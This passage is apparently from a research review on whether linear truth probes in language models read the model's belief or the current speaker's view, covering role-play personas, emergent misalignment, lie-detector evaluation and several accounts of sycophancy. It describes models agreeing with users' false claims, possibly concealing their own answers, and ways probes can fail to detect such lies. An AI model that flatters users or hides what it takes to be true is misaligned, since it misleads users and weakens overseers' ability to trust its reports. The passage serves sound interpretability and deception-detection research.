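Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, but in Kozlowski and colleagues' study a one-sentence political instruction moved the readings from one side of the probe to the other. How deeply the role is induced can't alone explain this difference. Heavier training does have larger effects in Sturgeon and colleagues' study of historical figures, but the political instruction is lighter than any method used there.

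The choice of topic explains more. Training leaves little doubt about settled facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth, and readings for these barely changed in the conversations or under the political personas. On many political claims, the training text differs by speaker. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used system prompts to persuade a model of false claims. The prompts reversed the readings of an ordinary truth probe for most claims, but not for the most blatant falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law. The aether fits this pattern less easily, because the matter is settled today and yet the persona gave it some protection. Competent people once defended the aether at length, so the training text contains more support for it than for the average error.

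The way a prompt presents a claim also matters. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write the most convincing prompts it could, which present the claim as information about the world. An instruction to play Darwin is no evidence that the aether exists. If a network treats the prompt as a source of information, its truth reading should change after the persuasive prompts but not after the role instruction, which is mostly what happened.

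Some of the remaining differences in results come from where each study probed the network. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of a statement in the user's turn. Kozlowski and colleagues probed the last position before the model replies, where the network needs information about what the speaker is going to say. Lampinen and colleagues probed the answer itself. Readings taken close to the speaker's words may follow the speaker more closely. However, Sturgeon and colleagues also scored their statements in the model's own turn, and their results did not change significantly.

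The studies also report their results on different scales. One result is a gap of 0.86 in a probe's total, while the political shift is a fall from 86% to below 50%. Adding 0.86 to a total of zero raises the probability from 50% to 70%, and going from 86% to 50% takes a drop of about 1.8 in the total. The political shift is therefore larger by a factor of at least two. This comparison is rough because each probe's totals depend on its training.

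### Three explanations of a changed reading

When a truth reading changes with the persona, the network's belief may have changed. Or the probe may have been tracking what the current speaker accepts, which is hard to distinguish from the facts when the speaker is a well-informed assistant. A third possibility is that the activations shifted in a way unrelated to truth, so a probe fitted in one context gives wrong readings in another. Sturgeon and colleagues favour a change of belief as the explanation for emergent misalignment, Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals they found to role-play, and Kozlowski and colleagues emphasise the changed geometry of the activations.

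Suppose the reading for a false claim has risen to "true" in a role. The explanations predict different results for three controls:

| Control | The belief changed | The probe reads what the speaker accepts | The geometry moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a speaker who knows better talk next | still true | false | no clear prediction |
| Retrain the probe on ordinary facts within the role | still true | still true | false |
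| End the role and set a task that depends on the claim | the model relies on the claim | it does not | it does not |

Changing the speaker distinguishes a changed belief from a probe that tracks what the speaker accepts. Retraining the probe distinguishes a probe of that kind from a shift in geometry, because the speaker also accepts ordinary facts, so the retrained probe will still track what the speaker accepts. Retraining the probe or giving the model a task after the role ends can distinguish a changed belief from a shift in geometry, and the task has the advantage of not using a probe.

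The argument between two copies of a model comes close to the first control. The readings reversed whenever the other side spoke, which is hard to describe as the network changing its beliefs at every turn. Similarly, when a user asked the model to review its statements about chakras, the model criticised them and the readings moved part of the way back, but not far enough for right and wrong answers to swap places.

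The opposite-day training doesn't count against this explanation. It removed directions that track what the speaker says, but a player on opposite day still believes the ordinary facts, so the training would not have removed a direction that tracks what the speaker sincerely accepts.

As another control against the same explanation, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false claims that the persona accepts from false claims that it rejects. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, and they infer that the truth probe was not just rediscovering what the persona would say. But a direction for what Darwin would accept is different from a direction for what the current speaker accepts, whoever that is. Without a persona, the current speaker is an assistant who rejects both kinds of claim, so a probe for the current speaker's view need not separate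 them. The result rules out that the truth probe reads a fixed record of Victorian opinion, but leaves open the more troublesome possibility that it reads the current speaker's view. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the idea that probes deliberately aimed at the persona's state might carry over to new situations better than ordinary ones.

After light fine-tuning, the retrained probe's truth direction was nearly the same as the original's, with a cosine of 0.97 (1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular). In the misaligned Llama model the cosine was 0.58, so the direction had changed substantially. Truth readings for denials of atrocities still rose with both probes, by 0.29 with the retrained probe and 0.48 with the original, so the change in direction can't fully explain the rise.

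The results for character training are harder to interpret because the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the choice of probe. At layer 56, the gap was 0.20 with the retrained probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original probe's direction and a scale recalculated on the trained model. The sign was the same in all three cases.

Kozlowski and colleagues kept their probes fixed across personas, as a developer monitoring a model probably would. The probes still classified ordinary facts correctly, so the truth direction can't have turned far. But if "liberal" moves towards "good" under one persona, and the probe's direction partly overlaps with "good", the probe will score every liberal claim as truer even if what the network represents as true hasn't changed. Training new probes on ordinary facts under each persona would test this. If the new probes gave the same readings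 on election fraud under every persona, the shift in geometry would explain why the original readings changed.

One experiment by Lampinen and colleagues gives some support to this possibility. They found a direction that pushes the model towards "Yes" when no conversation precedes the question. The same push moved its answers towards "No" after the conversation about chakras, but still moved them towards "Yes" after the conversation about consciousness.

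The best current explanation for the results with political personas and long conversations is that the probes read what the current speaker accepts as true. This accounts for the swings during the argument, the weak effect of stories and the stability of facts that every speaker accepts. Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of belief, because the model reasons from its false claims and nobody has asked it to play a role. But the speaker in those tests was always the Assistant. If the misaligned model were asked to write as a historian of the Holocaust and the reading returned to normal, that would show that the training had changed the Assistant but not the rest of the network's information.

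### When a prompt changes what counts as a lie

A lie detector needs examples of lies. Researchers usually get them by asking a model a question in a neutral setting, taking the answer as its belief, and counting a contrary statement in another setting as a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that this method can label honest statements as lies, because the second setting may have changed the model's belief.

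Their example is a system prompt that tells Gemini, Google's closed model, that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then gives its name as Qwen, which looks like a lie about a simple fact, but it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong evidence or something close to a trick. Other personas were much easier to end. For instance, when the prompt made the model a secret service agent, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always got it to call itself Gemini again.

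Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was only obeying its instructions. If so, "Pretend you are Qwen" should have worked as well as the original prompt, but it didn't. They also asked several models how likely such prompts were to appear in real use, and the models rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the secret-agent prompts. A model may therefore treat a prompt as information if it seems plausible and as a game if it doesn't.

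The evidence here is behavioural, since Smith and colleagues did not probe Gemini's activations in this experiment. The example also favours their argument. A system prompt is about as good a source as a model has on which company made it, so accepting the prompt may be quite reasonable. A prompt about Darwin gives no comparable reason to accept that the aether exists. The case shows that a prompt can change what a model takes to be true about itself, but other kinds of claim need to be tested separately.

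Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts reversed the readings of truth probes, but the models often gave up the prompts' claims in debate. The researchers conclude that the models never really believed the claims. Another interpretation is that the models believed them on the word of a single source, then revised those beliefs when given opposing arguments, as a sensible person might.

Some models claim to be the character they are playing while also admitting that they are language models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of 275 roles by Lu and colleagues, reports that Llama 3.3 70B readily takes on a human persona but tends to admit what it is when asked. In one reply, it said it was both a large language model and an engineer. When the researchers steered its activations away from the Assistant, it denied being a language model.

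Smith and colleagues point out that restricting a detector to known falsehoods doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to establish what the model knows in that setting. If the model is keeping up a lie, asking it doesn't help, since its answer may be part of the lie. A truth probe is the natural alternative, but if it reads what the current speaker accepts, its reading is for the persona. As in the 2024 Olympics case, such a probe would detect a persona's lies but not its sincere mistakes.

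A better reference would come from the same setting. Researchers could keep the prompt that has Gemini play Qwen and add a reason to hide the Qwen identity from one user. If the model then calls itself Gemini to that user and Qwen to everyone else, it is lying to that user, even though it really is Gemini.

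## Whether a model keeps its own answer when it agrees with a mistaken user

A model that normally names Canberra as the capital of Australia may name Sydney instead if the user first says, "I believe it's Sydney." Researchers call this shift towards a user's stated view *sycophancy*. As in role-play, the model says something it would otherwise reject, but nobody has asked it to play a part.

There are at least three accounts of the switch. On the *concealment* account, the network still takes Canberra to be the capital, and the model says Sydney because training has rewarded agreement. On the *updating* account, the network treats the user's claim as evidence and now takes Sydney to be the capital, as you might if a friend who lives in Australia told you so. On the *reporting* account, the model gives the user's view as it would give Anna's view of her cup. The question doesn't name a standpoint,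 so the network selects the user's, which the user's remark has made prominent, without changing its record of the facts.

| Test | Concealment | Updating | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact probe reads "Sydney is the capital" after the switch | false | true | false |
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | little effect | an effect that grows with the person's reliability | an effect that doesn't depend on reliability |
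| The user will not see the answer | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |

The prediction for probes assumes that the probe tracks the facts rather than what the current speaker accepts. A high score on ordinary statements doesn't guarantee this. The prediction for unseen answers assumes that the model conceals its view because someone will read its answer. If training has instead given it a habit of agreeing with users, it will say Sydney whoever reads the answer. So if the model still says Sydney when the answer is hidden from the user, that can rule out calculated flattery but not habit.

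### How factual probes read sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether probes for ordinary truth can detect sycophantic answers, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and took its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again after a short biography in which the user claims expertise and names an answer. One user claims to be a Stanford physics professor who has thought carefully about the question. When the model switched from its first answer to the user's, which happened on 8.5% of the questions, they labelled the new answer a lie.

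Each lie has a matching honest response to a prompt with the same question and biography. In the honest case, the user names the answer the model originally gave, and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest responses just by detecting agreement.

For comparison, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethics. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on the others and on the sycophantic answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen honest item a higher score than a randomly chosen dishonest one. Suppose two honest answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two sycophantic ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each honest answer with each sycophantic one gives four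 pairs, and the honest answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gives 0.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of item, and the five probes for ordinary truth also worked well on one another's items. But these five scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. Their truth readings were barely lower for answers the model had just switched to than for answers it gave from the start.

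This seems to count against concealment, since a network that still represented its first answer as right should represent the new one as false. But the probe may have failed because it was trained on full sentences, whereas the model's answers have the form "I believe the best answer is (A)", where a letter stands for the content. Researchers could check this by applying the same probe to right and wrong letters with no user opinion in the prompt. If it failed there too, its failure on sycophantic answers would not be evidence about sycophancy.

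A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe adds together separate directions. If factual truth lies along a direction f and honesty towards the user along a perpendicular direction s, and the test items for each don't vary in the other, then a probe with the direction f + s classifies both sets correctly, even though the network represents no general property along it. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be such sums.

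The probe trained on sycophantic answers may also be detecting something other than a lie. In every sycophantic item, the user's answer differs from the one the model would have given, while in the paired honest item the two match. The activations could reflect this mismatch on any of the three accounts, even if the model had changed its mind, just as a patient who accepts a doctor's correction still remembers having thought otherwise.

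### Whether the first answer is still the model's belief

The labels assume that the answer the model gives without pressure remains its belief after a professor has contradicted it. That would often be unreasonable. Take a question with four options, on which the model gives 60% to D and divides the rest equally among the other three. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options, says A. Such an expert is 0.8 / (0.2 / 3) = 12 times as likely to say A if the answer is A as if it is D. By Bayes' rule,

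odds of A against D = (0.133 / 0.6) × 12 ≈ 2.7

so the model ought to switch. If it had started with 95% on D, the odds would be only (0.0167 / 0.95) × 12 ≈ 0.2, and it ought to keep its answer.

Llama's behaviour roughly fits this pattern. It switched less often when it had been confident in its first answer, and also when that answer was correct. Concealment could explain this too, because people who want to please also give way most easily on points they are unsure of. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with only high-confidence items, where the model gave a probability above 0.5, and again with only items where the first answer was correct. But the model in the example passes the first filter at 60%, and it could pass the second while having good reason to defer to an expert.

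Another of their datasets shows that probe results depend heavily on the labels. They paired true and false statements with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so they labelled the true statements dishonest and the false ones honest. On these *expectation-inverted* items, a probe for literal truth should score near 0, and a probe for what the instruction calls for should score near 1. The factual probes scored near chance, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the inverted items scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it reversed them more often than not.

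The joint probe handled the inverted items as well as the ordinary ones, which required it to classify a false statement as dishonest in one context and honest in another. It is therefore closer to measuring whether the model is saying what it is supposed to say, rather than simply whether the statement is true. That is useful for detecting lies, but it doesn't show what the model believes about Paris or triangles.

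### Several truth directions, before and after post-training

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The ordinary cosine between two directions predicted transfer poorly, because the activations vary along fewer than 100 of some 8,000 possible directions and the rest is mostly noise. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

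similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' totals on the test items, and probes whose totals rise and fall together will sort the items alike. But the result does show that two truth directions can look unrelated by the ordinary cosine and still classify nearly every statement the same way.

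They also looked for directions at each level of generality. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. After removing several general directions and some shared by only a few domains, they could still find directions that worked well in one domain and performed near chance elsewhere. So a network can have both a broad truth direction and many narrow ones, and there may be no answer to which of them is *the* truth direction.

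Probes for factual, logical, definitional and fictional truth scored lower on sycophantic answers after post-training. They scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These probes used a stronger penalty on large weights than was used for the 0.55 result. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same drop, but only with the stronger penalty.

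Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The fall in AUROC is consistent with both the concealment account and the updating account. On the concealment account, post-training might give a model a separate way of representing lies told to users. On the updating account, the base model repeats the user's answer without quite accepting it, while the chat model accepts it more fully, so the factual probe has less to detect.

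Steering could have helped to decide between them, but Ying and colleagues steered only plain factual questions, in the 8-billion-weight Llama. They measured the difference in log-probability between a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type. Steering with directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 and the sycophancy direction lowered it more. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 1.05. They suggest that the network makes little use of the general direction when it answers factual questions, but they don't show whether it uses any of these directions when it gives in to a user.

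### Changing who makes the claim

The updating account predicts that a wrong claim will sway a model whoever makes it, and more so if the source is reliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four current closed models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, which another model had picked as the most plausible. They varied only who endorsed it.

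An expert, a textbook or several sources in agreement influenced the models' answers much more than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (20%, 50% or 90% correct). When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually chose the source's option. A model that changed its answers only to please the user would have chosen the user's. Merely reporting what a speaker believes doesn't explain the effect of reliability either, because a professor's opinion is no easier to report than a friend's.

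An unsupported claim still moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or a stranger. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured the user's extra influence on questions with no certain answer, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. They asked for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the prompt. One mentioned nobody's opinion, one said that a person with a common first name expected the outcome, and one said that the user did. The table gives the shifts in log odds when each model stated a single probability.

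| Model | Shift when a third party holds the belief | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If GPT-4o mini starts at 50%, a third party's belief raises it to 58% and the user's raises it to 60%. Most of its apparent deference to the user is therefore a response to someone having an opinion, whoever that person is. The 3-billion-weight Llama goes from 50% to 48% for the third party and to 63% for the user, so its shift towards the user's belief depends entirely on whose belief it is. These figures depend on the method, though. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five answers instead of one, the user's extra effect in the smallest Llama fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

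The extra effect could have causes other than flattery. A user who asks about a negotiation may well know more about it than a stranger named in passing, and the user's standpoint is also the easiest for a model to adopt. Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model states, whatever produces them.

They also compared each stated probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's other answers. The user's opinion increased the error when a model was already overreacting to the evidence and usually reduced it when the model was underreacting. This is mostly arithmetic, since raising a number moves it away from a target below it and towards one above it. Still, a sycophantic shift can bring a model closer to the probability it should have given.

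### Changing who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim swayed the models about as much in both conditions. The models understood the difference between the conditions, since they answered questions about it correctly and took it into account in a side task where one choice earned points only if the user received the reply.

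This is the most direct evidence against calculated flattery, but the design weakens it. In both conditions the prompt said that only factual correctness counted towards the score, so a model that flatters for approval would have no more reason to do so in public than in private. A stronger test would let the user's rating determine the score in the visible condition. If agreement still didn't rise, it would be hard to argue that the model hides its own answer to win approval.

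They then asked whether sycophancy and useful updating depend on the same parts of a network, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies, and so make those replies less likely:

estimated change in loss = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights with the highest average, leaving out those that mattered most for ordinary answers. The models became less sycophantic, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and performed about as well as before on general tasks. They also became less willing to accept claims from experts, references and tools, including correct ones. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy search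 with fresh examples. So sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources depend on only some of the same weights.

The role of the shared weights is less clear. To be influenced by a professor or a user, a network has to find their answer in the prompt and carry it to where it produces its own, whether it then believes the answer or only reports it. The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the shared weights aren't needed for every use of context. But they could belong to a mechanism for picking up other people's answers, which would be as useful for reporting an answer as for coming to believe it.

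A low sycophancy score can mean that a model judges claims well or that it ignores them. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and suggestions from more credible sources only 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

### Where the user's answer enters the network

If a network contains both the correct answer and the user's answer, it should be possible to follow them layer by layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) followed agreement with true and false claims, mainly in Qwen3-30B. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model might agree. They included only questions the model could answer correctly by itself.

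In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, and a difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly. Steering along the sycophantic direction made the model accept more false claims but barely changed its agreement with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct behaviours.

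But the two labels differ only in whether the claim is true, so any network that can check subtraction will separate them. This shows that the network represents 18 − 12 = 5 as wrong even in a reply that agrees with it. That would support concealment or reporting if the model had agreed on its own, but without steering its rate of false agreement was close to zero. Most of the false agreements used to find these directions were presumably written for it, and recognising an error in text it was given is different from keeping a belief while agreeing with a user who contradicts it.

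In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using only questions on which the model adopted the user's wrong answer. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they converted the activations at the last word into probabilities for the four answer options, as if that layer were the final one. All four probabilities stayed near 25% up to layer 16. After that, the probability of the correct option rose sharply if the user had stated no opinion, and the probability of the user's option rose sharply if the user had stated one. The network therefore doesn't seem to compute the right answer at this position and then replace it.

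The user's opinion has an effect before the network begins to favor either option. Chen and colleagues copied activations at the last word from the run without an opinion into the run with one, which began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. To check that this early effect came from the opinion and not from the change of letter, they also made prompts in which only the correct answer's letter changed. With these prompts, copying had no effect before layer 17. The opinion thus reaches the last word several layers before the network retrieves an answer, and then biases what it retrieves.

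They traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads in the early layers and trained probes on those heads for the correct answer and the user's answer together:

| Attention heads | No opinion stated | User states a wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Early heads that carry the opinion | neither answer strongly | the user's answer |
| Later heads that retrieve the answer | the correct answer | the user's answer |

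Switching off the early attention heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. Mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion in questions without lettered answer choices, and the same set carried it in conversations where the user objected to a correct answer.

These results count against a strict version of concealment, in which the network works out its own answer and then outputs a different one. They don't show whether the model is updating or reporting. Removing the opinion heads restores the correct answer, but this could also happen if the model had updated on the user's testimony, since a belief based on testimony goes away when the testimony is removed. The early heads resemble the pointers in lookback because they seem to indicate which answer the user prefers and leave the retrieval to later layers. Researchers could test this by switching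 off the early heads and asking the model what the user believes. If it could no longer answer correctly, the heads would be part of how it ordinarily looks up a speaker's view.

The probe's position also matters. Because attention reaches only earlier words, nothing a user says after the list of options can change the activations at the options. If those activations already mark D as correct, a probe there will find a "kept" answer however much the user objects later, whether or not the network still relies on it.

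Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asks "Are you sure?", another set of heads suppresses the model's first answer and promotes a new one. None of the three accounts was made for this case, because the user has given no answer for the model to accept or report. The updating account comes closest to fitting, since people tend to ask that question when they suspect a mistake.

### Answers that a model adopts and then rates as false

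*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what a user does in a follow-up message from any answer the message contains. The user could ask again, agree, or object, with or without naming an answer, and the named answer could be right or wrong. The open models tested rarely corrected a mistake unless the message contained an answer, which they then tended to adopt. For Qwen2.5-7B, 81 answers were still wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Naming the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording.

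Models that adopt whatever answer they are given might be copying it rather than weighing evidence. Qwen and Llama usually repeated the user's words exactly. Copying does not easily explain why a source's track record affects closed models, but those models are far more capable than the ones Tran studied.

Tran also trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect answers using the models' first answers, then applied it unchanged to later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's correctness score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The score therefore tracked something like whether the model keeps an answer, or whether the answer is the kind it keeps, more than whether the answer is true. A developer using this probe on Qwen would be less likely to catch a mistake once the model had repeated it. The pattern held for Qwen on new questions and found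 some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold in four other models.

Another measurement, in which Tran had Qwen judge whether its own current answer was true, gave a different result. When Qwen had dropped a correct answer for the user's wrong one, the probability it gave to "true" was on average 0.85 lower than for its first answer. So the model adopted an answer and, in a separate judgement, rated it as almost certainly false. Concealment and reporting both predict this, whereas a model that had updated should have rated its new answer as true. The strength of this evidence depends on what the model sees when it makes the judgement. If it sees the whole conversation, it rejects an answer it has just given, even though it is still under the same pressure. If it sees only the question and the answer, the result shows only that it would have rejected the answer had nobody suggested it,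 which is true of every sycophantic item by construction.

### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning may also change its answer because of what it writes. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that commit a model to the user's mistake. He tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on school science questions that they could usually answer. Each question followed a conversation that gave the user a personal stake. In one, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation, rather than earthquakes and volcanoes, occur at the edges of tectonic plates.

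For each sentence in the reasoning, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. If 80% of the continuations from before the sentence reach the correct answer and 20% of those from after it do, the sentence has an importance of 0.6. He called the sentence a sycophantic *anchor* if its importance was at least 0.5. In the tsunami conversation, the model started out well. Then it wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards the user's answer, and the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4. In the 8-billion-weight model derived from Llama, 87% of the sycophantic replies contained an anchor, while only 13% of the correct replies contained a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5.

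Probes detected sycophantic anchors with 73 to 78% accuracy, compared with 55 to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine the agreement, which builds up as the model writes. This seems right for the Llama-based model. But in the smallest model, the probe was already 68% accurate before the reasoning began and reached only 77%, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing was there from the start.

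He suggests that the model actively suppresses its knowledge of the correct answer. This remains a conjecture, because his probes distinguish types of sentence and don't show what happens to the correct answer after an anchor. In two of the four models, a classifier that saw only the words did at least as well as the probe when the threshold for anchors was lower. The most common kind of anchor, at 41%, was a plausible but false argument for the user's answer. A network that reads its own false argument could end up accepting it, and would then have changed its answer because of evidence it had made up.

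### Which account fits which setting

Updating fits the closed models best, at least for short factual questions and a single stated opinion, mainly because a source's record affects their answers and they follow a better source over the user. This evidence covers only the models' answers, and it doesn't explain the user's extra influence.

For small open models, reporting is at least as good an explanation. Dedicated heads bring in the user's answer before the network retrieves anything, the models often repeat that answer word for word, and one model rates the answer it gives as false. The very small Llama models in *BASIL*, which followed the user but ignored a third party, also fit reporting if they reliably pick up only the user's standpoint, but they fit a trained habit of agreement equally well.

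Updating explains conversations like the one about the tsunami least well. A grandmother's misfortune is not evidence about plate boundaries, so something else must have moved the model. Sympathy for the user would give the model a motive to conceal its own answer, but its reasoning led openly to the wrong answer, and the probability of the correct answer fell along the way. Perhaps in such cases the model first defers to the user and later changes its own answer, in which case what a researcher measured would depend on when they measured it.

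The main confound in the probing studies is that a sycophantic answer always differs from an honest one in several ways. It contradicts the model's earlier answer, it is usually false, and it follows a disagreement with the user. The users in Ying and colleagues' study are also experts, which gives a model a good reason to change its answer in the cases labeled as lies. A cleaner experiment would have an expert and a user with no qualifications make the same wrong claim, and would keep only the questions on which the model adopts the claim in both cases. It would first check that the fact probe works on those questions when nobody has offered an opinion.

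The researchers could then give the model a task that depends on the answer without asking for it. For example, after the model agrees that Sydney is the capital, they could ask it to plan a school trip to the Australian parliament. If it books a coach to Canberra, it has kept its answer, but if it sends the children to Sydney, the user's claim has affected its plans as well as its reply. According to the updating account, an unqualified user shouldn't have that effect unless the model gives far too much weight to what people tell it.
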